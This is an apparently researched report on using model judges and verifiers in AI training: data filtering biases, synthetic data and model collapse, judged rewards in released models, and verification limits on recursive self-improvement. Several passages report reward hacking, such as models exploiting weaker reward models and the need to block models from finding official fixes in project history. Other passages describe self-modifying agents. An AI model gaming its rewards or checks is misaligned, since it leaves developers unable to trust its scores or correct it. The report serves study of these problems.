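| Step | General English pages | Mathematics, code and science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by subject | 100.8 | 10.2 | 111.0 |
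| Removing near-duplicates | 47.0 | 5.7 | 52.7 |
| Simple rules | 14.9 | 4.6 | 19.5 |
| Quality classifiers | 6.7 | 3.1 | 9.7 |

The classifiers halved what was left, but cheaper steps had already removed more than four fifths of the text.

To build its classifier for English pages, Reflection had a strong language model label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not. On a small set of pages that staff had labelled by hand, the classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for DCLM's classifier and 52% for FineWeb-Edu's, which is barely better than chance. The comparison favours Reflection because its staff chose the pages using their own idea of quality and to test for particular weaknesses. They included, for example, well-written pages on taboo subjects, which would not get a high grade for school use.

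Training runs are a fairer test. Reflection fitted a curve to the loss of models of several sizes trained on data filtered by DCLM's classifier. Based on that curve, those models would need 1.35 times as much computation, averaged over sizes, to match models trained on data filtered by Reflection's own classifier.

Reflection divided English pages into 20 tiers and used the top nine, repeating the best pages about twice. In its experiments, the best cutoff loosened as training runs grew, from the top three tiers for the smallest runs to the top six for the largest. A long run limited to the very best pages would have to repeat them too often. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. A strict verifier may therefore be less useful in pretraining when developers have plenty of computing power but not enough text.

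### What the filters throw away

FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models trained on each collection predict other kinds of text. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
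|---|---|---|
| Research papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Filtering made both groups of tweets much harder to predict, so most of this loss probably comes from discarding informal writing in general. But it also widened the gap between them, raising perplexity on African American English from 2.5 to 3.0 times that on white-aligned English.

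A page's style can affect its quality score even when its content stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With this classifier and two from NVIDIA, 5% to 7% of the reworded pages passed a threshold that the originals had failed. Some of the rise may be deserved, since clearer writing can be easier to learn from.

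Part of the problem is the large model's grades. When people graded 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most when the text was reworded, so the difference on ordinary pages may be smaller. Still, a classifier trained to copy such grades will also learn their errors.

Filters trained on examples instead of grades also have biases. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that DCLM's classifier learned to give news articles lower scores because its examples of good text are nearly all questions and answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

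Simple rules can be just as harmful. Reflection applied a widely used set of rules to the mathematics, code and science pages in its final collection, and found that the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens. Blocklists of offensive words can also do harm. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four toxicity filters had flagged. A list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged.

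### Why choosing human text is not pure self-improvement

Yang and colleagues include web filtering in their account of self-improvement because a model selects the training data. However, the filter supplies very little of the information. If it keeps 9% of pages, each decision carries less than half a bit on average. A 1,000-token page contains about 3,900 bits at the perplexity of 14.5 that Penedo and colleagues measured on Common Crawl text. Most of those bits reflect choices of wording rather than useful knowledge, but any knowledge on the page came from its author.

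A model can therefore learn from pages that the judge could not have written, and can even learn facts the judge does not know. The information limit on a model's own answers does not apply here, because the pages contain information about the world that did not come from the judge. In FineWeb-Edu, the judge had 70 billion parameters and the learner had 1.7 billion, so the learner also benefited from a stronger model's judgement.

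Better models could still be better judges of text and so select better training data for the next models, but this loop can only select from what people have written.

### Text written by models

Developers have models rewrite good text to get more of it. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used an open Qwen model with five prompts, one of which adds questions and answers to a passage. NVIDIA had previously rewritten only the top tier of Nemotron-CC, and rewriting the second tier produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last five trillion.

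The verification depends on the kind of text:

- **Code.** NVIDIA ran programs that check rewritten Python for syntax errors and poor style. This is an outside signal, though it does not show that the code does what it should.
- **Translations.** NVIDIA translated web pages from nine languages into English and kept those that its quality classifiers rated highly. After training had begun, it found that advertisements and everyday chat were getting high scores. A further check by a language model removed about 10.6% of the tokens, and accuracy rose slightly in a trial.
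- **Indian languages.** *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates English text and keeps a translation only if it passes a quality check, if necessary after a rewrite. People review a sample to improve the prompts and checks.
- **Science questions.** One model wrote hard questions inspired by scientific texts, then answered them without seeing the texts. The filters that NVIDIA describes for these answers deal with length and odd habits of the model, not correctness.

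Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) relied more heavily on synthetic text, which made up 40% of its training mixture. For some of this text, the developers sampled several answers to each question and discarded the question if the answers all agreed or were entirely inconsistent. R-Zero later used a similar filter.

Rewritten text seems to be about as useful as the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) continued training one model on 10 billion tokens of real web text, synthetic questions and answers based on it, or a mixture. Average scores rose from 37.3% to 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. If this holds in longer runs, the main benefit of rewriting is getting more training text from a limited supply of good pages.

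Synthetic questions can have a larger effect on particular skills. NVIDIA had a model extract facts from Wikipedia and turn them into questions. Adding these to the last 100 billion training tokens of a smaller model raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 40.2% to 50.2%. The questions put facts supplied by people into a form that made them easier to retrieve. In another trial, questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 30.8% to 41.9%, but on a broader exam only from 64.8% to 66.6%. Some of the larger gain may come from familiarity with the format.

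### Model collapse and verification

As synthetic text spreads, later models may train on the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. As the output got worse, rare content tended to disappear first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the original text in every round made the decline much milder.

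*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), objected that new synthetic text usually joins the old data instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a "model" is just an estimate of an average from N human measurements, and its squared error is v on average. It generates N new measurements, and the next model is estimated from those alone. Each generation adds another v, so the error after n generations is nv, which grows forever. If every batch stays in the pool, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data and adds only v/n². The total is

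v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65v,

however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression. But accumulation only limits the damage. The error never falls below v, where it started, because the synthetic batches add noise and no facts.

For synthetic data to improve a model, something has to select the better samples. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unverified samples from an earlier model did worse than that earlier model, even though it had 50 times as much data. When a verifier selected the samples, the new model's accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's quality. A fairly weak verifier was enough for the new model to overtake the earlier one, scoring around 0.6 on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and perfect verification scores 1.

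Repeated use of an imperfect verifier is riskier. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for linear regression that retraining on verified synthetic data can help at first but eventually moves the model to what they call the verifier's "knowledge center". For example, suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate is 14, and the verifier favours samples near 9. If each round moves the estimate halfway towards 9, it goes to 11.5, 10.25, 9.6 and 9.3. The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows towards 1. The verifier's scores would not reveal that it is best to stop after the second round.

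In experiments on mathematical reasoning in *Spend Wisely* (2025), performance also improved and then declined when a reward model filtered the same amount of synthetic data in each round. Increasing the amount each round usually gave steadier gains, although some runs still declined after very long fine-tuning.

In pretraining, a classifier's bias toward Wikipedia-like prose could have the same effect if each generation of models rewrote the previous generation's text and the same classifier selected the results. The Nemotron pipelines start mostly from pages that people wrote, so their classifiers' errors have less chance to build up.

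## Model-judged data and rewards in the post-training of released models

Pretraining filters mostly select from pages that people wrote. In post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, developers also use models to judge text that models wrote. In their technical reports, developers are fairly open about where they do this, but they seldom measure how much it helps.

### Constitutional AI

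The first prominent case came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them. They began with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, and the first stage went as follows:

1. The model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as one for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
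2. A prompt asks the model to criticise its answer in the light of one principle, picked at random.
3. The model rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

At this stage, the model uses its judgement to revise an answer rather than to choose between answers, so the gain depends on how much better the revision is than the first attempt.

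In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a judge model that has read one of the principles estimates the probability p that the first answer is better. This probability becomes the label for training a reward model. The reward model fits the label best when σ(r_A − r_B) = p, where r_A and r_B are its scores for the two answers, so for a label of 0.8 the target difference in scores is about 1.4. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the target difference at or below 0.41. The reward model learned from about 183,000 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

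The 52-billion-parameter assistant was then trained by reinforcement learning with this reward model, and human raters found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained entirely on human labels. With too much training, it began adding stock phrases that assured people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". When Bai and colleagues skipped the criticism and asked directly for a revision, small models' revisions got worse, but large models' revisions were not noticeably different.

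### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the six rounds of post-training that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. In each round, people compared answers from recent models, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Meta then used rejection sampling, in which the latest chat model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. Meta fine-tuned the model on these answers and other examples, then applied DPO to pairs that people had ranked. The new human comparisons in every round kept the reward model's training data close to the generator's current answers, as in co-training.

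For programming, Meta relied more on running code. Its smaller models improved when they trained on programs written by the largest one, which has 405 billion parameters. But in early experiments, the largest model did not benefit from training on its own programs, and sometimes got worse. Meta then had the model write tests for its solutions, run them and repair what failed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after repair. The tests could reflect the model's misunderstandings, but running them still gave it information it lacked when it wrote the solution.

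Some programming answers are hard to run, for example when they are fragments of a larger program. For these, an earlier version of Llama 3 gave one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard problems. Meta then had the answers to some of the hardest problems revised until they passed. A judge can therefore harm training even if its individual verdicts are accurate, because filtering changes which problems the model trains on.

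### DeepSeek-R1's filtered data

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 in alternating stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Midway through, the current version of the model wrote several solutions to each problem as training data for the next version. DeepSeek discarded solutions that were wrong, mixed languages or were hard to read. It then added data for other tasks and fine-tuned the original base model on the resulting 800,000 or so examples.

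| Examples | Number | How DeepSeek checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems whose answers a program can check | Part of about 600,000 | Fixed rules, such as a match with the known answer |
| Other reasoning problems with known answers | The rest of the 600,000 | An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the solution with the known answer |
| Writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks | About 200,000 | Partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's own training data |

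In the second row, a model gives the verdict, but most of the information comes from the answer key. The model only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is much easier than deciding whether a solution is right without a key.

DeepSeek limited its use of judges that have no answer key. It did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to exploit them during long training. A later version of the paper adds that the final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Rewards based on human preferences were used only in the last 400, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

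### Kimi K2's self-critique

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, went further and had a model judge its own open-ended answers during reinforcement learning. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the method works like this:

1. Prepare the critic. During fine-tuning, K2 learns to judge from collections of preferences, some public and some Moonshot's own.
2. Generate. K2 writes several answers to a request with no checkable answer, such as one for a story.
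3. Compare. K2, now acting as critic, compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics (written criteria) and ranks them.
4. Train. The ranking supplies the reward, and training makes the better-ranked answers more likely.
5. Update the critic. K2 also attempts problems with checkable answers throughout training. The results of those checks keep retraining the critic on K2's latest outputs.

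For the fourth step, K2's training minimises the average of

(r − r̄ − τ · log(π/π_old))²,

where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that request, π and π_old are the answer's new and old probabilities, and τ sets how strongly training resists change. The expression is zero when π = π_old · exp((r − r̄)/τ). This is the softer weighting from the theory of one round. If τ were 1, an answer scoring half a point above average would become about 1.65 times as likely.

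K2 judges answers against three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics reward clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Prescriptive rubrics target known forms of reward hacking by forbidding an answer to open with praise for the question or to explain why the answer is good. People write the third kind for particular requests. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own assessment of quality.

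The fifth step is meant to stop the critic from drifting. It can update the critic on the kinds of mistakes in K2's current reasoning, which should help it judge open-ended answers that contain arguments or calculations. It is less clear why checked mathematics would help a critic judge whether a story is dull. Moonshot reports improvements in creative writing and other open-ended tasks, but credits them to the whole method without a comparison run in which the critic stayed fixed.

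Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because they penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. Updating the critic on checkable problems would not necessarily correct this bias, because an answer key for mathematics does not penalise overconfident advice. The bias resembles the verifier's blind spot in the theory of repeated rounds, except that the developers wrote this one into the rubrics.

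K2's training also uses model judges for tasks that are partly checkable. A program counts words when an instruction sets a length limit, a language model judges vaguer requirements, and another check screens for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. A separate judge checks for factual claims that the supplied documents do not support.

To teach K2 to use software tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. Models acted as users, a simulator produced the tools' responses, and a judge kept only the attempts that met the task's rubric. Moonshot describes this as large-scale rejection sampling. Because a simulator can be wrong about how a tool behaves, Moonshot added real programming environments, where running tests shows whether the code works.

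### What changed in 2026

By late 2026, rewards from automatic checks or rubrics were a standard part of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Older reward models output a single number, while newer generative reward models are language models that can reason about an answer in writing before scoring it.

NVIDIA trains such judges with reinforcement learning on human preference data and some synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the judge's accuracy on two public tests rose steadily during this training. NVIDIA chose generative judges because earlier work had found that they handle unfamiliar answers better, which reduces the risk of reward hacking.

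The judge can come from a different developer. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA trained Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge answers and had it compare every pair of answers to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 answers. NVIDIA also adjusted the reward for length and gave a bonus to short answers that were good enough.

NVIDIA found that as its models grew more capable, they became better at exploiting the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. Having the reward model write out its reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA therefore built the reward model from Ultra itself and trained it on more data. This reward model can also follow principles supplied with the request, so developers can correct a newly discovered weakness by changing the principles instead of retraining it.

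DeepSeek returned to using a single network to generate and judge answers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced reward models that output a number with rubrics and a generative judge, which is the model being trained. Reinforcement learning improves both the model's answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human labels, because the model can apply its reasoning to judging. This differs considerably from R1, where DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of training. A shared network can collapse into approving everything, as happened in Soft-SVeRL without safeguards, so preventing this depends heavily on the rubrics and the few human labels.

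In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot extended its judges from conversation to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents. The judges supplement automatic checks. A test can establish that a program runs, and the judge then assesses whether the result is useful and looks good. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model cannot optimise for just one. Where a numerical measure exists, Moonshot still uses it. For example, the reward for reading text in images depends on how many characters the model gets wrong.

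Developers also tend to use the two kinds of reward in separate training stages. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trains the model first on a mixture of tasks with verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, and then on human preferences.

Automatic checks also need safeguards. When NVIDIA trained a model to repair software, it used hidden tests to judge the repairs, but the model could have found the official fix in the project's later history. NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked the commands that could download it again.

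### Merging specialists

Another change affects how verdicts reach the released model. DeepSeek used to finish with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it instead trained specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, each with its own rewards, and then used more than ten of them as teachers for one student. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the relevant teacher. With π for the student, π_i for teacher i and w_i for that teacher's weight, the student minimises

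Σ w_i · D(π‖π_i).

The student can learn much more from each answer with a teacher than with a verdict, because a teacher gives a probability for every possible next word at every position, while a verdict gives one score for the whole answer. But the final stage has no verdicts that could correct a teacher, so the student will probably copy any bad habit that a judge rewarded in a specialist.

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a similar arrangement. According to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort.

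Developers sometimes use other companies' models to build such teachers. For one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve about 95,000 mathematics problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compared the solutions with reference answers, and about 545,000 passed. After training on these and other data, followed by reinforcement learning, the teacher scored 92.5% on a set of olympiad problems. The student had scored 84.5%, and DeepSeek's model 88.0%. The teacher thus outscored the model that had supplied its solutions, at least on this test, but its gain depended heavily on that model and on the reference answers.

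### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training. OpenAI's fullest account is *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024), which covers safety training for its o-series reasoning models. A model reads OpenAI's safety policies and writes answers that reason about them. A judge with access to the policies filters these answers, and the model in training learns from the ones that pass, without seeing the policies. The same judge then supplies a reward for reinforcement learning. In tests on a smaller model, using only the filtered examples or only the reinforcement learning gave results between those of no safety training and the full method. The judge's reward therefore improved results beyond what filtering alone achieved, but no run removed the judge from both stages while keeping everything else the same.

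Anthropic still uses a method derived from Constitutional AI. It says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Google says in its *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) that it uses the model to help control the quality of training data, and that it combines verifiable rewards with generative ones. Neither account gives the share of training that depends on a model's judgments.

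### How much the judge contributes

In the published recipes, open-ended judgements nearly always have some outside source behind them:

| Model | Judge of open-ended answers | Outside information behind its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A reward model trained on a model's choices | Written principles, human comparisons for helpfulness |
| Llama 3 | A separate reward model | New human comparisons in each round |
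| Kimi K2 | K2 itself | Preference data, rubrics, checkable problems |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | A larger Qwen model | Human comparisons |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The model in training | Rubrics and a few human labels |

None of these cases tests the strong form of the thesis, since none relies only on a model's own judgement. The trend does suggest that models need fewer human labels to become usable judges. But developers choose a method for its cost as well as its quality, so the popularity of model judges does not show that they are as good as the people they replace.

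A direct test would train the same model with and without the judge, or with a better and a worse one. The closest published evidence compares successive stages of training. R1's last stage combined rule-based rewards with reward models. During that stage, R1's scores on two tests of general helpfulness rose from 62.1% to 87.6% (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6% to 92.3% (Arena-Hard), while its score on AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar pattern for Qwen3-32B, whose last stage also mixed rules with model judges. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 89.4% to 93.8%, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 67.2% to 65.7%.

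These figures suggest that judged rewards mainly improve the qualities that judges look for, and may slightly worsen performance elsewhere. But language models also grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so part of the gain could come from biases shared by the training and test judges, such as a preference for a certain layout. The stages changed both the prompts and the rewards, so the comparisons cannot separate their effects.

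*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* points out that most published recipes report the gain from a whole mixture of data, which doesn't show what each dataset contributes. That paper trains a 120-billion-parameter model on five expert-built datasets one at a time. Training on software tasks alone raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. This isolates the contribution of a dataset, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tasks from that of their graders.

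A model may be able to learn from rubrics without a judge. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher sees a question and its full rubric, while the student sees only the question and learns to imitate the teacher. Nobody scores the student's answers during training. If this works as well as judged rewards, much of the benefit credited to judges may come from the rubrics, which describe what a good answer should contain.

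## Verification and the speed of recursive self-improvement

Developers choose their rubrics, judges and training data by training models with different options and comparing the results. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites Anthropic's report that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If AI systems build better AI systems, which then do this work better still, the result is recursive self-improvement.

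In AI research, the verifier is usually an experiment. When Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, the generation–verification gap closed in two or three rounds. But each new experiment brings in outside information, so research need not stall in the same way. Experiments require computing power, time and judgement, which may limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

### The bottleneck argument

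AI is making ideas and code faster to produce, but checking whether they work may stay slow. Suppose verification takes 30% of research time and does not speed up, while AI makes everything else ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 30 + 70/10 = 37 days, making research 2.7 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the 30 days of verification would remain, so research would be at most 3.3 times faster.

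More generally, if verification takes a share v of the time and becomes s times faster, while the rest becomes w times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (v/s + (1 − v)/w).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With v at 30%, it gives these results:

| Speed-up of verification | Speed-up of everything else | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| None | 100 times | 3.3 times |
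| 2 times | 10 times | 4.5 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Verification already takes up 30 of the 37 days, so speeding up everything else a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves little extra time. Doubling the speed of verification would save much more.

Making ideas easier to generate also creates more to verify. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to a training recipe, and 10 of them would help. A quick test passes 80% of the helpful changes and 5% of the useless ones, so 8 helpful changes pass along with about 50 useless ones. Only about 14% of the changes that pass are real improvements, and each one that passes needs a larger experiment to find out whether it helps. Ten times as many ideas of the same quality would need ten times as many of these larger experiments.

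Unreliable work slows progress in a similar way. If a task takes a person ten hours, checking an agent's attempt takes two, and half the attempts fail, then each success takes four hours of checking. The person finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast, however quickly the agent works.

The arithmetic itself is not in dispute. People disagree about how large the share of verification is, and whether it will stay slow.

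### The case for slower progress

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three assumptions behind a runaway loop: models can keep improving themselves, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to undermine all three assumptions. Lambert argues that adding agents and computing power to a problem brings more waste and repetition, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

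Much of this friction concerns verification. Agents can already tune a model to lower its loss on a test set, because they have a single number to improve. But people may not find a model with a lower loss more useful, and a released model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one score. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks.

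Lambert also invokes the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In a related argument, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed merely to avoid slowing down.

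On the simplest reading of that estimate, each gain in AI leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large. If the fraction is a fifth, one unit of progress becomes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 units, and if it is a tenth, 1.11 units. AI would then add 11% to 25% to the progress from people and chips, a real benefit but not an explosion. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

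### The case for faster progress

The research group Forethought has done much of the work on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing more chips. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens once AI systems do all the research. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

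If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 2, a first doubling that took 12 months would be followed by doublings that took about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. At r = 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, so progress would slow down even though AI did all the work. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, which Eth and Davidson think is quite plausible given past rates of progress.

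However, the formula treats research effort as one quantity. If researchers must test ideas on a fixed stock of chips, better software does not increase effort in proportion. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that better researchers choose more informative experiments.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which he treats as a precedent for AI development.

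### Whether verification speeds up too

Some verification in AI research is already automatic. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the model builds on the good ones. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development, because it found faster matrix-multiplication code, better data-centre scheduling and simpler chip circuits for Google. The faster code cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%, so the compounding effect was small.

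The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the same approach to an agent's own code. It tests each new version instead of requiring a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine did. A coding agent rewrites part of its own program, the new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system archives working versions for later ones to build on. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the underlying language model.

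That is a large gain in programming, but it doesn't show how much better the agent became at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) stresses that stronger agents need not have stronger improvement mechanisms. People also chose the score in both systems. A computer could then check thousands of candidates against that score, but it could not check whether the score was the right one.

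Chen and colleagues rank verdicts by reliability:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers.
2. Running the output, as with tests and benchmarks.
3. Learned judges, such as reward models.
4. The model's own confidence or consistency.

They observe that self-improvement has been stronger where verdicts were more reliable, but describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) comes closer to a measurement by counting 55 self-improvement loops and rating their fields on a five-step scale of how hard results are to check. All but two loops are in fields rated on the three easiest steps, and the correlation between difficulty of checking and number of loops is −0.75.

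However, this correlation may arise because researchers build loops where experiments are quick and easy to publish, as Chen and colleagues suggest when discussing their own collection of papers. If so, the count shows where loops are easy to build but doesn't show that they cannot work elsewhere.

A-Evolve-Training, a system described in the survey, went beyond optimising a single program and ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched training runs and used the results to select what to keep. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, it detected that its development score was reaching record highs while its external results stayed the same, and it began to treat a high development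 score as evidence against a candidate.

An automated researcher can therefore sometimes detect that its own verifier has gone wrong. But in this case it needed the external results to do so, and people had set the goal and the range of methods it could try.

AI could also shorten verification by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. If verification time fell by the same factor, the 30 days in the earlier example would become 13, the overall speed-up would rise from 2.7 to 5.0, and the ceiling would rise from 3.3 to 7.7. Efficiency on these tasks has been doubling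 about every three months, so a bottleneck calculated from today's figures could soon be out of date.

The models also did badly on other tests of research judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chen and colleagues report a test of twelve frontier models on 1,099 research proposals, which were reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness ratings. All twelve models tended to be too optimistic about the proposals.

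These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers set the tasks in TasteVal and the model only had to find an efficient way to complete them, while in METR's test the model had to come up with something worth measuring. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish judging a given research direction from thinking of one. Better verifiers would help with the judging, but even with excellent ones, a system could still spend years on a question that no longer matters.

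### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Developers can't test every idea at full scale, so they try most of them on small models. If a run using 1% of the final run's compute reliably identified the better idea, developers could test a hundred ideas with the compute needed for one full run. Verification would then take relatively little compute, and making ideas easier to generate would speed up progress fairly directly.

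Small runs can predict some things well. Scaling laws, for example, forecast how far the loss will fall as a model grows. But Lambert objects that nobody knows how much economic value a lower loss will bring. The recipe that works best in small runs also may not work best in larger ones. At Reflection, for example, the best results came from stricter filtering of web pages in small runs than in larger ones. Xu and colleagues also found that training runs with identical settings could differ considerably, so an AI system that tries thousands of changes on small models will find many that succeeded only by luck.

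Economists describe this dispute in terms of how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Let L be the factor by which AI multiplies labour, and hold computing power for experiments fixed. If the two inputs have equal weight, a standard formula gives the speed of research as

(½·L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes √L.

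| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |

The top row is Amdahl's law again, with experiments taking half the time instead of 30%. Below an elasticity of 1, the research speedup always has a ceiling. At 1 or above, research can speed up without limit, even if experiments do not get faster.

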